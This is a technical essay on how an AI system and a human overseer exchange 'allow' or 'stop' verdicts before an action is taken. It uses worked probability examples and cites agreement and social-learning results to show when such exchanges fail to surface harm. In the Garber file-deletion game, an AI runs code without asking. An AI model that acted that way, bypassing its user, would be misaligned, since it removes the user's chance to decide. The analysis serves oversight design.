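The AI gives the same verdict throughout each of its cells. If it says "allow", it rules out every state in which it would have said "stop", so any announcement that removes states from the list removes at least one whole cell. It never removes the AI's true cell, because the AI's verdict there is the one it announced. An AI with m cells can therefore remove states at most m − 1 times, and by the same reasoning an overseer with n cells can do so at most n − 1 times. If m and n are finite, the announcements must eventually stop removing states.

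The exchange is over once a reply strikes off no states, because no later announcement will strike off any either. Suppose the AI has just said "allow" and both parties have struck off the states where it would have said "stop". If the overseer's reply strikes off none of the remaining states, the AI has learned nothing and will say "allow" again in all of them. That repetition strikes off nothing either, and the same holds for every announcement after it. Only the opening announcement can strike off nothing and still be followed by announcements that do, because it is not a reply to anything.

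At most m + n − 2 announcements can strike off states, and one opening announcement that strikes off nothing may come before them, so the last strike comes no later than announcement m + n − 1. Liang's bound for posteriors is the same, and Krasucki gives m + n rounds. In the nine-state example the bound is 5, and the last strike comes at turn 3.

For two parties, the bound is often much lower, because informative announcements have to alternate. Suppose the overseer reads a panel with five possible displays, and the AI can distinguish a million sensor readings. Her announcements can rule out states at most four times. The AI's informative announcements can come only before, between and after hers, so there are at most five. Counting one uninformative opening, that makes at most ten announcements, while the other formula allows about a million. In general, the last informative announcement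 comes within twice the number of cells of the party that has fewer. If the parties' estimates only need to be close, *The Complexity of Agreement* gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of cells.

If the parties share a union-consistent rule, a reply that contradicts the previous verdict always rules out at least one state, so the exchange is still going on. This is because both verdicts are common knowledge once nothing more can change, and by the theorem of Cave and Bacharach they must then match. A matching reply doesn't show whether the exchange is over, because it can also rule out states. In state 4 of the example, the AI's "stop" at turn 3 matched the overseer's, but it ruled out three states and took her from 1/2 to certainty.

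### Exchanges with no fixed length

Long exchanges happen because ruling out states in one cell can lead the other party to rule out states in an overlapping cell, and so on along a chain. Suppose all states are equally likely, and one of the AI's cells contains one harmful state and one harmless one. In that cell the AI puts the probability of harm at 1/2 and would say "stop" at once. The same harmless state is also in one of the overseer's cells, with a second harmless state and a harmful one. In that cell she puts the probability of harm at 1/3 and would say "allow".

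If the AI opens with "allow", she can rule out the harmless state that she shares with the AI's first cell. That would leave her at 1/2, so she would say "stop". If she says "allow" instead, the AI knows that her cell is not the one containing that state, and it rules out the second harmless state in that cell as well. This second state may belong to another of the AI's cells, where the AI then moves from 1/3 to 1/2. The chain can have any number of links, and if the true state is in the last cell, the parties can say "allow" once for every link before one of them says "stop".

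*Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) gives a case in which such chains never end. The state is a whole number from 1 upwards, and Ann, Bob and Carol each have partial information about it. Each announces the number if they know it and 0 if they do not. Bob exchanges messages privately with Ann and with Carol, in stages. The true number is 4. Ann and Bob both know that it is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4.

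At first everyone says 0. The useful inferences concern numbers that Ann and Bob already know to be false:

- Ann would know the number if it were 5. Bob cannot tell 5 from 6, so after her message he would know which of the two it was.
- Ann cannot tell 6 from 9, so after his next message she would know which of those it was.
- Bob cannot tell 9 from 10, and Ann cannot tell 10 from 13, and the chain continues through ever larger numbers.

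Carol can tell numbers apart only by their remainder after division by 4. If the number were 1, she would have to rule out 5, 9, 13 and so on before she could announce it. The chain rules these out one after another, so infinitely many remain after any finite number of stages. She could announce 1 or 2 only at stage ω, the first stage after all the finite ones. The number is really 4, so she says 0 at that stage. Through Bob, this 0 starts another endless chain, which runs through 7, 8, 11, 12 and so on. By the end of that chain, at stage ω·2, Carol has ruled out every multiple of 4 except 4 itself. She tells Bob, and Bob tells Ann.

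Everyone has been saying 0, yet they have not reached consensus. Crescenzi points out that as long as they agree on 0, there is some state in which they would have disagreed. When they agree on 4, they would agree in every other state too, so nobody can learn anything more.

Crescenzi also describes the messages as actions. A correct guess at the number earns 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and choosing 0 always earns 0. Each person picks the action with the best worst case, so they choose 0 until they are sure of the number. The three people watch one another's choices for an unlimited time, and what they see eventually makes this safe default unnecessary.

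Crescenzi does not present such exchanges as practical, but says they become necessary when each message reveals very little. Computers and sensors have finitely many states. If the numbers stop at some large value, the exchange becomes finite, but its length grows with that value. The alternation described above gives an AI and an overseer more protection, because it limits the exchange whenever either has finitely many cells, even if the other has infinitely many.

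### Agreement that reverses

A second example also has nine equally likely states and the same threshold, but the action does harm in states 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The AI's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 9} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, with posteriors of 1/3, 0 and 1. The overseer's cells are {1, 4, 9} and {2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8}, with posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3.

Suppose the true state is 1. The parties could work this out by pooling their information, because 1 is the only state in both the AI's cell and the overseer's. On its own, each is at 1/3 and inclined to allow. What happens next depends on when each party speaks.

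| Round | AI speaks first | Overseer speaks first | Both speak at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI: allow | Overseer: allow | AI: allow; overseer: allow |
| 2 | Overseer: allow | AI: stop | AI: stop; overseer: allow |
| 3 | AI: allow | Overseer: stop | AI: stop; overseer: stop |
| 4 | Overseer: allow | AI: stop | AI: stop; overseer: stop |

If the AI speaks first, its "allow" rules out states 5 to 8, the harmful states that would have made the overseer say "stop" in her second cell. That cell is now {2, 3}, where the action is harmless. She would now say "allow" in both of her cells, so her reply rules out nothing and the exchange is over. Both parties say "allow" from then on, and the action does harm.

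If the overseer speaks first, her "allow" rules out every state in her second cell, including states 2 and 3. That leaves the AI with only state 1, so it says "stop". It would have said "allow" in states 4 and 9, the two remaining harmless states, so she rules them out and changes to "stop".

When the human and the AI speak at once, each chooses a verdict before hearing the other's, then rules out the states inconsistent with the verdict it hears. Both say "allow" in round one. The AI learns from her "allow" what it would have learned if she had spoken first, so it changes to "stop" in round two. She changes to "stop" in round three.

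The other eight states have the same outcome under all three orders. In states 2, 3, 4 and 9, the parties end at "allow" and gain 2. In states 5 to 8, they end at "stop" and get 0. In state 1, they lose 3 if the AI speaks first and get 0 under the other two orders. So the average payoff is (8 − 3)/9 = 5/9 when the AI speaks first and 8/9 otherwise.

One round of matching verdicts is not consensus. A system that acted as soon as the two verdicts matched would take the two "allow"s of round one as the answer in state 1 and earn 5/9, the same as if the AI had spoken first, so it would lose the benefit of having both speak at once.

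The same mistake is possible when the parties take turns. Suppose the example has seven more harmless states, 10 to 16, and all 16 states are equally likely. The AI cannot tell the new states from 5 to 8, while the overseer can tell that the state is one of the new ones, but not which. The AI's third cell now has a posterior of 4/11, so the AI opens with "allow" whatever the state is. In state 1, the overseer replies "allow", as she would in states 4 and 9 and in all the new ones. She would have said "stop" if the state were in her second cell, so the AI can rule out states 2 and 3. It now knows that the state is 1 and says "stop", and the overseer then says "stop" too. If the designer had treated the overseer's first answer as final, the action would have gone ahead with her approval.

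Exact posteriors can reverse in the same way. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an exchange in which two parties announce 1/4 four times between them and then jump to 3/4. Each party's announcements of 1/4 gradually rule out cells in which that party would have announced 0 or 1, and the posterior becomes 3/4 once the last of these cells is gone. With a threshold of 0.4, the parties would move from "allow" to "stop" after four matching numbers. If they announced only verdicts, both would say "allow" forever, because a party that would have announced 0 also says "allow", so the harmless states that keep both parties at 1/4 are never ruled out.

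### When to act on the verdict

The parties can tell that their exchange is over by checking the list after every reply. If the party that just spoke would have given the same verdict in every state that was on the list before it spoke, its reply has removed nothing from the list, and no later verdict will differ from it. In the second example with the AI first, the overseer's "allow" meets this condition immediately, and the exchange ends in round two. When both speak at once, the two "allow"s do not meet it, because six states come off the list in that round.

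A system that has only the verdicts cannot run this check, because almost any sequence of verdicts could be the start of a rational exchange. It also needs some information about what the parties know, and the number of cells each party has is enough. With the five-display panel, the last strike comes no later than the tenth announcement, and the verdict given in that announcement is the one they will settle on. A control system that releases or cancels the action could therefore wait for the tenth announcement and act on it. This limit depends on modeling the overseer's information correctly. If she also draws on something she overheard in the corridor, she has more than five cells, and ten announcements may not be enough.

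If the overseer has the last word after a single round, she can allow harm that one more message from the AI would have prevented. Suppose there are five equally likely states, with harm in 1, 2 and 3. The AI's cells are {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, and the overseer's are {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3}. In state 1, the AI is certain of harm and says "stop". It would also have said "stop" in its other cell, where its posterior is 1/2, so the overseer learns nothing. Her posterior stays at 1/3 and she says "allow". The AI then repeats "stop". In states 4 and 5 it would have switched to "allow" after hearing her verdict, so she now knows the state is 1 and changes her verdict to "stop".

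If the overseer had the last word after one round, she would have allowed an action that the AI knew to be harmful, even though neither had reasoned badly. If they had exchanged posterior probabilities of harm instead, the AI would have announced 1, and a rational overseer would have agreed immediately. When they exchange only verdicts, the AI has to say "stop" again after hearing her "allow".

The action has to wait while the exchange is running. The procedure doesn't specify what to do if time runs out while the verdicts differ. A designer can make "stop" the default for that case, but this can block an action that is worth taking on average. In the first example, cutting the exchange off after turn 2 would block the action in states 1, 2 and 3, where its average payoff is 1/3.

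### Who speaks first

Order can also change the outcome when parties announce numbers. In Krasucki's example, there are six equally likely states and the parties announce averages, which can stand for expected damage here. The damage in states 1 to 6 is 0, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 4. One party's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and the other's are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. The true state is 1, where there is no damage.

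If the first of these parties opens, it announces 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. It would announce the same in {3, 4}, but 3.5 in {5, 6}, so the parties rule out states 5 and 6. The other party is then left with {1, 3}, where the average is 1/2. It would also announce 1/2 in its other cell, {2, 4}, so its reply rules out nothing, and they agree on 1/2.

If the other party opens, it announces 4/3. It would have announced 5/3 in its other cell, so the parties rule out the even-numbered states. The first party then knows the state is 1 and announces 0, and they agree on 0.

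If the parties stop whenever the expected damage is above 0.4, they stop in one case and allow in the other. If they exchanged only one-word verdicts under the same rule, the order would make no difference. The average damage starts above 0.4 in every cell of either party, so both would say "stop" in every round.

The same thing goes wrong in Krasucki's example as in the second example above. Before anyone speaks, each party's announcement depends on which of its cells it is in, so each could tell the other something useful. The first announcement then rules out the states that made the listener's announcement vary between cells, so the listener's reply is no longer informative.

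Which party should speak first depends on the case. If the AI and the overseer swapped cells in the second example, it would be better for the AI to speak first. If both write down an opening verdict before either sees the other's, they avoid the loss in both versions of that example, and the overseer forms her first opinion on her own evidence.

Houy and Ménager (2005), in *Communication, consensus and order. Who wants to speak first?*, studied whether people who communicate in order to learn can settle the order of speaking themselves. They proved that if it is common knowledge in a group that some members disagree about which of two protocols to use, both protocols lead to the same consensus value. An open and lasting dispute about who goes first is therefore a sign that the order doesn't affect the outcome.

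For an AI and an overseer who share payoffs and a prior and act on the agreed verdict, the averaging in Aumann's proof shows something stronger, that it cannot be common knowledge that the AI expects a higher payoff if it speaks first and the overseer expects a lower one. If it were, the AI-first order would have to do both better and worse than the other order on average over all the states that Liang's ant can reach, which is impossible. If such a dispute does arise, the parties' payoffs or priors differ, contrary to the design.

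In the second example, the parties can reveal the state just by saying who they would rather have speak first. In the cell {1, 2, 3}, the AI expects (−3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1/3 if it speaks first and (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3 if the overseer does. In its other two cells, the order doesn't affect the payoff. The overseer has the same two expectations in {1, 4, 9} and is indifferent in her other cell. If the true state is 1 and both honestly say they would rather have the overseer start, each reveals its cell. State 1 is the only one in both cells, so they can stop without exchanging a verdict. Negotiating the order is therefore already an exchange of information, and a designer who allows it has to include it in the procedure.

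Both parties have to know the order in which they send verdicts, whatever it is. *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol* (Voorneveld and Tsakas, 2011) showed that parties who exchange messages in pairs may never reach consensus if they have even slightly different information about the protocol. Messages that cross on a network can cause this kind of failure. In state 1 of the second example, suppose the overseer sends "allow" and then receives "allow" from the AI. She takes this for a reply. The AI would have replied "stop" in state 1, so she rules out state 1 and becomes certain that the action is harmless. But the AI sent its "allow" before her message arrived. When her message does arrive, the AI knows that the state is 1 and says "stop". It would not say that in any state she still considers possible, and the procedure gives her no next step. To prevent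 this, each verdict should include the number of the last verdict its sender had received.

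## Judging whether the agreed verdict is the right one

The verdict the AI and the overseer agree on is, on average, at least as good as what either would have decided alone. It can still differ from the decision they would make if they pooled their information.

### Why listening never hurts on average

Suppose the AI speaks first and the overseer replies. She could always repeat the AI's verdict, or always give the verdict she had in mind before it spoke. She instead picks the verdict with the higher average payoff given everything she knows, so her reply is on average at least as good as either. By the same argument, each later verdict is on average at least as good as the one before it. The consensus is therefore at least as good, on average, as either party's first verdict.

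Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, call the first half of this argument the imitation principle. It requires that the parties share payoffs and a prior, and that each announces the verdict that currently looks best to it. The guarantee is weaker for parties that care about later rounds, because they may have a reason to give a poor verdict now to draw a more revealing answer from the other side. Let a party's loss be the gap between its average payoff and what someone who knew the true state would earn, and let δ be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. Huang and colleagues proved that if neither party could gain by changing its own plan, a party's loss is at most 1/(1 − δ) times the other's loss in the previous round. With δ at 0.9, this limit is ten times the other's loss.

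The guarantee is about averages, so the exchange can make things worse in a particular state. In state 2 of the warehouse, where the bent bracket holds, the operator alone would have allowed the pull and gained 2, but the exchange led her to stop it. She still had good reason to take part, because when she sees an empty aisle, deciding alone earns her an average of (−3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1/3. With the exchange, she allows the pull only in state 3 and earns an average of 2/3.

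Exchanging verdicts sometimes adds nothing. In the nine-state example where the order of speaking mattered, the parties earned 5/9 when the AI spoke first, the same as the AI would have earned by deciding alone. They could have earned 8/9 by pooling their evidence.

### An exchange that recovers everything

The file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues shows how much exchanging verdicts can achieve. Without messages, the highest average payoff the user and the AI can get is 7/4, when the AI runs legacy code without asking. If the AI always waits, they average 1. The table gives the payoff of running the code in each case and the average each party expects before hearing anything.

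| | Legacy code | Modern code | User expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI expects | 1 | 0 | |

Some mistakes here are worse than others, so a single threshold on the probability of harm no longer works. Instead, each party says "allow" when the average payoff of running the code is at least 0. This rule is union consistent because each case has a fixed payoff.

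If the user speaks first, she says "stop" on version 1.0 and "allow" on version 2.0, which tells the AI the version. The AI already knows the type of code, so it can reply with the pooled decision, "allow" if the version and type match and "stop" if they don't. The user can work out the type of code from that reply, and she agrees with the decision. They run the code only in the two matching cases, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most they could get by pooling their information.

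If the AI speaks first and the code is modern, it rates allowing and stopping equally. The convention is to allow at a tie, so the AI says "allow" for both types of code and the user learns nothing. Her reply still reveals the version, so they reach the same verdict one turn later. If the convention were to stop at a tie, the AI's first verdict would reveal the type of code, and the user could reply with the pooled decision.

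Throughout the exchange, the AI waits for the user's answer. In the best play without messages, the AI asks only when the code is modern, so the user can infer the kind of code from being asked. But the AI then runs legacy code without asking, even on version 2.0, where it fails and loses 1. By exchanging verdicts, the AI can convey the same information without bypassing the user.

However, the payoffs give the AI no reason to prefer waiting. Once the user has spoken, the AI knows both facts, and it could run or cancel the code on its own and still average 2. Garber and colleagues proved that, with a single round of messages, some optimal plan has the AI never waiting if the human can convey everything she has observed, and some optimal plan has it always waiting if the AI can convey everything it has observed. Both conditions hold here, because each side has only two possible observations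 and two possible words.

In a variant with three versions, exchanging only "allow" or "stop" conveys too little information to guarantee the right verdict. Code of type A gains 1 on version 1.0, loses 2 on version 1.1 and gains 3 on version 2.0. Code of type B loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 3 on the other two. All six combinations are equally likely. The user expects −2 on version 1.0, 0.5 on 1.1 and 3 on 2.0, so her opening "stop" identifies version 1.0, and the AI can then reply correctly. Her "allow" leaves both 1.1 and 2.0 possible. The AI now expects 0.5 from type A and 3 from type B, so it says "allow" for both. Type A code then runs on version 1.1 and loses 2, and neither party notices the mismatch.

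Exchanging verdicts earns 8/6 on average, while pooling their information would earn 10/6. The best play without messages also earns 8/6, but it requires the AI to run type A code without asking. The exchange therefore gives the user the final say without lowering the average payoff, but it doesn't close any of the gap to 10/6. A larger vocabulary can also reduce the user's say. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one additional message changes the AI's best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

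### Two red signals that go unnoticed

In the next example, the parties' verdicts match from the start and are wrong exactly when the evidence of harm is strongest. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are harmful. The AI and the overseer each run a test that shows red for harmful or green for harmless. Each test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the action is harmful, and the two tests err independently.

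A test can show red in two ways. Either the action is harmful and the test is right, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or the action is harmless and the test is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of harm after a red is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. After a green it is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. If the parties shared their test results, two reds would raise the probability of harm to 0.064/0.1 = 0.64, while one red and one green would cancel out and leave it at 0.10.

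With the usual stakes, a gain of 2 against a loss of 3, the threshold is 0.4. One red result isn't enough to reach it, so each party says "allow" whatever its test shows, and both verdicts are common knowledge before anyone speaks. The theorem of Cave and Bacharach holds here, but the parties learn nothing from each other.

Always allowing earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.50 on average. Pooling would change the verdict only after two reds, which happens in 10% of cases. Allowing then loses 5 × 0.64 − 2 = 1.2 on average, so stopping raises the overall average by 0.12 to 1.62. This gain looks small because most actions are harmless, but pooling would stop the 64% of harmful actions for which both tests are red, while the exchange stops none.

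Suppose the gain is 1 and the loss 3, so the threshold is 0.25. One red is now enough for "stop", and a green still means "allow", so the first verdict reveals the speaker's test result. If the AI says "stop" and the overseer has seen red, her probability rises to 0.64 and she agrees. If she has seen green, it rises only to 0.10 and she says "allow". The AI then infers that her test was green and changes its verdict to "allow" too. If the AI starts with "allow", she knows its test was green, and "allow" is the right verdict whichever color she has seen. In all four cases, they agree on the verdict they would have reached by pooling their test results. This earns about 0.76 on average, compared with 0.66 for either party alone.

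Both versions use the same tests and prior, and only the stakes differ. The table shows what happens at each threshold where the pooled decision depends on the tests.

| Threshold | First verdict | Pooled decision | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 to 0.64 | always "allow" | stop after two reds | always "allow" |
| 0.10 to 0.31 | "stop" on red, "allow" on green | stop after two reds | same as pooled |
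| 0.027 to 0.10 | "stop" on red, "allow" on green | allow only after two greens | same as pooled |
| 0.007 to 0.027 | always "stop" | allow only after two greens | always "stop" |

The last row shows the opposite failure. If a harmful action loses 49 and a harmless one gains 1, the threshold is 0.02. One green leaves the probability of harm at 0.027, so both parties always say "stop". Two greens, which occur in 58% of cases, would lower it to 0.007. The parties could earn 0.38 on average by pooling their evidence, but they earn 0 by exchanging verdicts. An overseer might take the unanimous "stop" as a sign of danger, even though the combined evidence usually shows that the action is safe enough to allow.

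A verdict is informative only when the party giving it might have seen evidence on either side of the threshold. In the first row, nothing that a party could see on its own would lead it to say "stop", so the listener learns nothing about its test from its "allow". The AI's "allow" for type A code on version 1.1 was uninformative for the same reason, since the AI would have said "allow" for either type. A designer can check for this problem in advance by listing the verdict that each of a party's cells would produce. If the verdicts are all the same, the listener learns nothing from that party's first verdict, and if this is true of both parties, further rounds won't help. The stakes set the threshold, so the designer can't move it just to make the verdicts more informative. The next section describes ways to change the message instead.

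### Why exact probabilities reveal more

If the AI announced its posterior in this example, it would say 0.31 or 0.03, and the overseer would know the color of its test. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 a single step takes both parties to the pooled posterior. The speaker's cells will almost certainly have different posteriors, so the listener can tell the cell from the number. The only posteriors that cells commonly share are 0 and 1, and a listener who hears either one needs no further detail.

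The exceptions depend on an exact coincidence. One is the symmetric version of the file-deletion story, where every mismatch does harm and both parties continue to assign harm a probability of 1/2. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2011) gives the same case for a group of any size. Each member sees the result of their own fair coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Everyone assigns this a probability of 1/2, everyone knows that everyone does, and a vote would be right half the time.

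A small change to the prior removes the coincidence. Suppose version 1.0 has a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50. An AI with legacy code then puts the chance of harm at 0.49, and one with modern code puts it at 0.51. The user can work out from the number which code the AI has and settle the matter. The 2023 example by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which both parties repeat 1/4 before jumping to 3/4, depends just as much on exact weights. They chose the weights so that the first speaker would announce exactly 1/4 in every cell. If the weights were slightly different, the first announcement would reveal the cell.

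The parties don't recover in the same way when they exchange verdicts. With the threshold at 0.4 and version 1.0 at 0.51, both still say "stop" whatever they have seen and still earn 0. In the example with the red and green tests, the parties fail to notice two reds for every prior probability of harm between 0.04 and about 0.14. So this failure, which is rare when the parties exchange posteriors, is common when they exchange verdicts.

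Mossel and colleagues proved a stronger result for parties whose signals, like the two tests, are independent of each other once we fix whether the action is harmful. Any posterior these parties agree on equals the pooled one, however they came to agree.

To see why, give each party's signal a score, the logarithm of how many times likelier that signal is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. Independent scores add up, and the pooled posterior rises with their total. Once the parties agree on a posterior, a party's own score gives no further information about the probability of harm. Given the agreed posterior, the pooled posterior is therefore uncorrelated with each party's score, and so with the total. Since the pooled posterior always rises with the total, the two can be uncorrelated only if the total is fixed. The agreed posterior therefore determines the total and must equal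 the pooled posterior.

The matching files don't satisfy the condition. Given that running the code will do harm, the version determines the type of code, so the two observations are not independent. Independence is not enough when only verdicts are exchanged, as the two red tests show.

### When new evidence keeps arriving

So far, each party has seen all its evidence before the exchange starts. A monitor watching a running system keeps receiving new readings. These eventually correct a mistaken consensus, but that can take surprisingly long.

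Suppose the AI and the overseer each get a new red or green reading every period, still right 80% of the time, and then announce their verdicts at the same time. The threshold is 0.4, and the prior is 0.09 instead of 0.1 to avoid a tie. The action is harmful, and both parties see a red, then a green, then three reds.

| Period | Each party's readings | Posterior from own readings | Posterior after hearing the other | Verdict |
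|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 red | 0.28 | 0.28 | allow |
| 2 | 1 red, 1 green | 0.09 | 0.09 | allow |
| 3 | 2 reds, 1 green | 0.28 | 0.13 | allow |
| 4 | 3 reds, 1 green | 0.61 | 0.37 | allow |
| 5 | 4 reds, 1 green | 0.86 | 0.70 | stop |

In period 1, both parties would say "allow" after either color, so neither learns anything from the other's verdict. In period 2, a party that had seen two reds would say "stop", so each infers from the other's "allow" that the other did not see two reds. The probability of not seeing two reds is 0.36 if the action is harmful and 0.96 if it is harmless, so the odds of harm fall to 0.36/0.96, or 0.375, times their previous value.

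By period 4, each party would say "stop" on its own readings alone, but the other's earlier "allow" keeps its probability of harm at 0.37. Together they have six reds and two greens, which put the pooled probability of harm at 0.96. Repeating the verdicts within period 4 wouldn't help, because a party that said "allow" in period 2 would say it again in period 4 whatever had happened since, so the listener learns nothing from it. In this run, each party would have done better alone, although the exchange is better on average.

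*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies this process for groups of any size. The truth is one of two possibilities and never changes. In every period, each member receives a new private signal, chooses the action that currently looks best, and sees what all the others chose. Everyone eventually learns the truth, so the paper compares how fast they learn it. The probability that a person alone makes a mistake in period t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of the signals. If n people shared all their signals, the rate would be n times r. When they see only one another's actions, the rate stays below a fixed limit however large the group is. For signals that follow a bell curve, the limit is 4r, so four people who share their signals will eventually make fewer mistakes than a thousand who see only one another's choices.

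The limit arises because everyone may settle on the wrong action early on. A member will then switch only if their private evidence is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's apparent agreement, and the consensus looks a little firmer after each period in which nobody switches. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink because it results from correct reasoning, not from a wish to conform. They proved that if a wrong consensus has lasted a long time, then almost certainly each member's own signals, taken alone, strongly favor the right action. A person deciding alone, by contrast, chooses wrongly only when their signals are misleading.

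The effect can begin almost immediately. Harel and colleagues enlarged the group while weakening each member's signals, so that the total evidence per period stayed the same. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will repeat the first period's majority choice over any fixed number of periods. In their example, that choice has at most about an 84% chance of being right, and the group does no better over those periods, even though each one brings enough new evidence to improve the decision.

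Their proof requires that everyone sees everyone else and cares only about the current period. Huang and colleagues removed both restrictions and found a limit on learning speed that holds on any network where information can travel from each member to every other. If the members learned very quickly, their actions would soon be far better evidence than anyone's private signals. Everybody would then ignore their own signals and follow the others, so the actions would carry no new information and learning could not stay quick. With signals that are right 90% of the time, a group of any size learns less than ten times as fast as one person. In a group of 1,000, at least 99% of the private evidence is lost. For the 80% readings in the table, the same formula gives a limit of about 12 times the speed of one person.

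A group cannot avoid the loss by following a cleverer rule than "choose what looks best now". Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proved that no set of rules can speed up every member's learning beyond a fixed limit, whether or not the members are rational. Each verdict has to be right and also inform the others, and these aims conflict. To be almost always right when the action is harmless, a member has to go along with a unanimous "allow" even if its own readings point the other way. But if all members do this, there is some chance that they all say "allow" forever when the action is harmful.

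Some improvement is still possible despite the conflict. Brandl showed that members of a large group who all see one another can come close to the limit by following their own signals when these strongly favor one answer and otherwise copying the most popular choice of the previous period.

These limits do not constrain an AI and a single overseer, because two parties who shared every reading would learn only twice as fast as one. For two parties, the loss is a delay like those in the table, during which both have evidence for "stop" but keep saying "allow". A long record of matching verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the later verdicts would have been the same whatever the readings were.

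### When a large group ends up with the truth

If each party receives its evidence only once, no later reading can break a wrong consensus. Gale and Kariv (2003), in *Bayesian learning in social networks*, studied people who see only their neighbors' actions and can change their own action at each date. If the network is connected enough, everyone eventually chooses the same action, though their beliefs may still differ. This happens with the red and green tests when the AI sees red and the overseer sees green. Both say "allow" forever, one with a belief of 0.31 and the other with a belief of 0.03. Gale and Kariv saw no reason why the common action should be the one people would choose if all signals were public.

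In large groups, the agreed verdict is often the right one. In *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) studied people who each receive one signal, independent of the others given the truth, and then repeatedly announce their best guess to their neighbors. They proved that the chance that everyone settles on the truth approaches 1 as the group grows, provided two conditions hold. Anyone who sees another person's guesses must also be seen by that person, and the signals must vary finely enough that no particular belief has a positive probability, which rules out ties.

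The same three authors sketch the reasoning for an infinite grid of people in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (2012). By some late time, almost everyone has settled on the same answer. Some pairs of people are so far apart that no information could have passed between them by then. Given the truth, their answers are independent, yet they almost always match, which is possible only if each answer is nearly certain in advance. So the truth determines the answer, and because the signals favor the truth, the answer is the right one.

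Both conditions matter. Without mutual watching, a few people can mislead everyone. In one example, five members of a royal family watch one another and the whole public watches them, but only one royal watches a single commoner. If every signal is right two-thirds of the time, all five royals start out wrong in one case in 243. Each commoner then finds the royals' agreement more convincing than their own signal and adopts the mistake, however large the public is. Ties can also prevent people from reaching the right verdict. In another example, people stand in a line and each receives a yes-or-no signal that is right two-thirds of the time. If they stick to their own signal at a tie, two neighbors who share a wrong signal will never change their minds, and a long line will almost certainly contain such a pair.

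Mutual watching is unnecessary if signals can be arbitrarily strong in both directions. Mossel and colleagues proved in a 2011 paper that once the best actions are common knowledge in a large group with such signals, those actions are almost certainly right. In the royal family example, the public goes wrong because no commoner could have seen evidence strong enough to outweigh the royals. When strong signals are possible, some evidence would always make a person dissent, so it is informative when they don't. The same requirement applies to two parties, where the speaker's possible evidence must fall on both sides of the threshold.

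Adding channels between people does not always improve the result. Mueller-Frank (2010), in *A General Framework for Rational Learning in Social Networks*, gives an example in which people who announce exact posteriors reach the pooled posterior on a network with some links missing, but not when everyone hears everyone else.

Patience can also lead a group to the wrong verdict. In their paper on strategic learning, Mossel and colleagues describe a king who is the only person a large population can see. He learns from a small court and, through a regent, from a larger bureaucracy. He threatens that if anyone departs from a fixed action in the early rounds, he will choose the same action forever, revealing nothing he learns. The people value his later, better-informed choices, so they comply, and their own signals never reach anyone. However large the population is, there is a fixed chance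 that everyone ends up wrong. If the people cared only about the present round, they would act on their own signals from the start, and with high probability the whole group would learn the truth.

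## Choosing a more informative message

With the red and green tests and a threshold of 0.4, both parties said "allow" whatever they saw, so neither could tell when both tests came up red. A designer who can't improve the tests or change the stakes can still choose what the parties send before they settle on a verdict.

### Four messages compared

In the same case, the AI now speaks first. Its probability of harm is 0.31 after a red and 0.03 after a green. Stopping is justified only after two reds, which raise the probability to 0.64. The AI sends one message, the overseer replies with the verdict that now looks best to her, and the AI adopts it.

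| The AI's message | After green | After red | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "allow" | "allow" | 1.50 |
| Agreed code for the test result | "green" | "red" | 1.62 |
| Alarm when its posterior is above 1/7 | no alarm | alarm | 1.62 |
| Posterior | 0.03 | 0.31 | 1.62 |

If the AI sends the code, the alarm or its posterior, the overseer learns the color of the AI's test and can reply with the pooled decision. Sending the code raises the payoff as much as sending the exact posterior does. The verdict is also one bit long, but it doesn't raise the payoff, because the AI sends the same verdict for either color.

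If the AI's evidence has only two possible readings, the alarm is the same as the code. The two differ when the evidence varies in strength, as a risk score does. The AI should then sound the alarm whenever its evidence, combined with the worst the overseer could have seen, would justify stopping. A red on the overseer's test multiplies the odds of harm by 4, and the threshold of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2/3. The alarm should therefore sound when the AI's own odds are above 1/6, a probability of 1/7. An AI that puts the probability of harm at 0.2 would say "allow" if asked for a verdict, but it should sound the alarm, because a red on the overseer's test would take them both to 0.5.

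If the alarm stays silent, "allow" is right whatever her test shows. If it sounds, she reports the color she saw and the AI gives the verdict. The verdict is "stop" if she saw red, or if she saw green and the AI's own posterior is above 8/11. This gives the same decision as pooling their evidence, however finely graded the AI's evidence is, provided the two parties' evidence is independent given whether the action is harmful. She has to look at her test only when the alarm sounds.

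### Sincere verdicts and coded ones

A verdict is sincere if it is the one that currently looks best to the party giving it. The AI could use the two old words as a code, with "stop" meaning that its test was red. That "stop" is not sincere, since at 0.31 the AI would allow the action if it had to decide alone. The AI still has good reason to say "stop", because about 38% of the time the overseer has also seen red, and then they avoid an action that would lose 1.2 on average. Otherwise she replies "allow" and they lose nothing.

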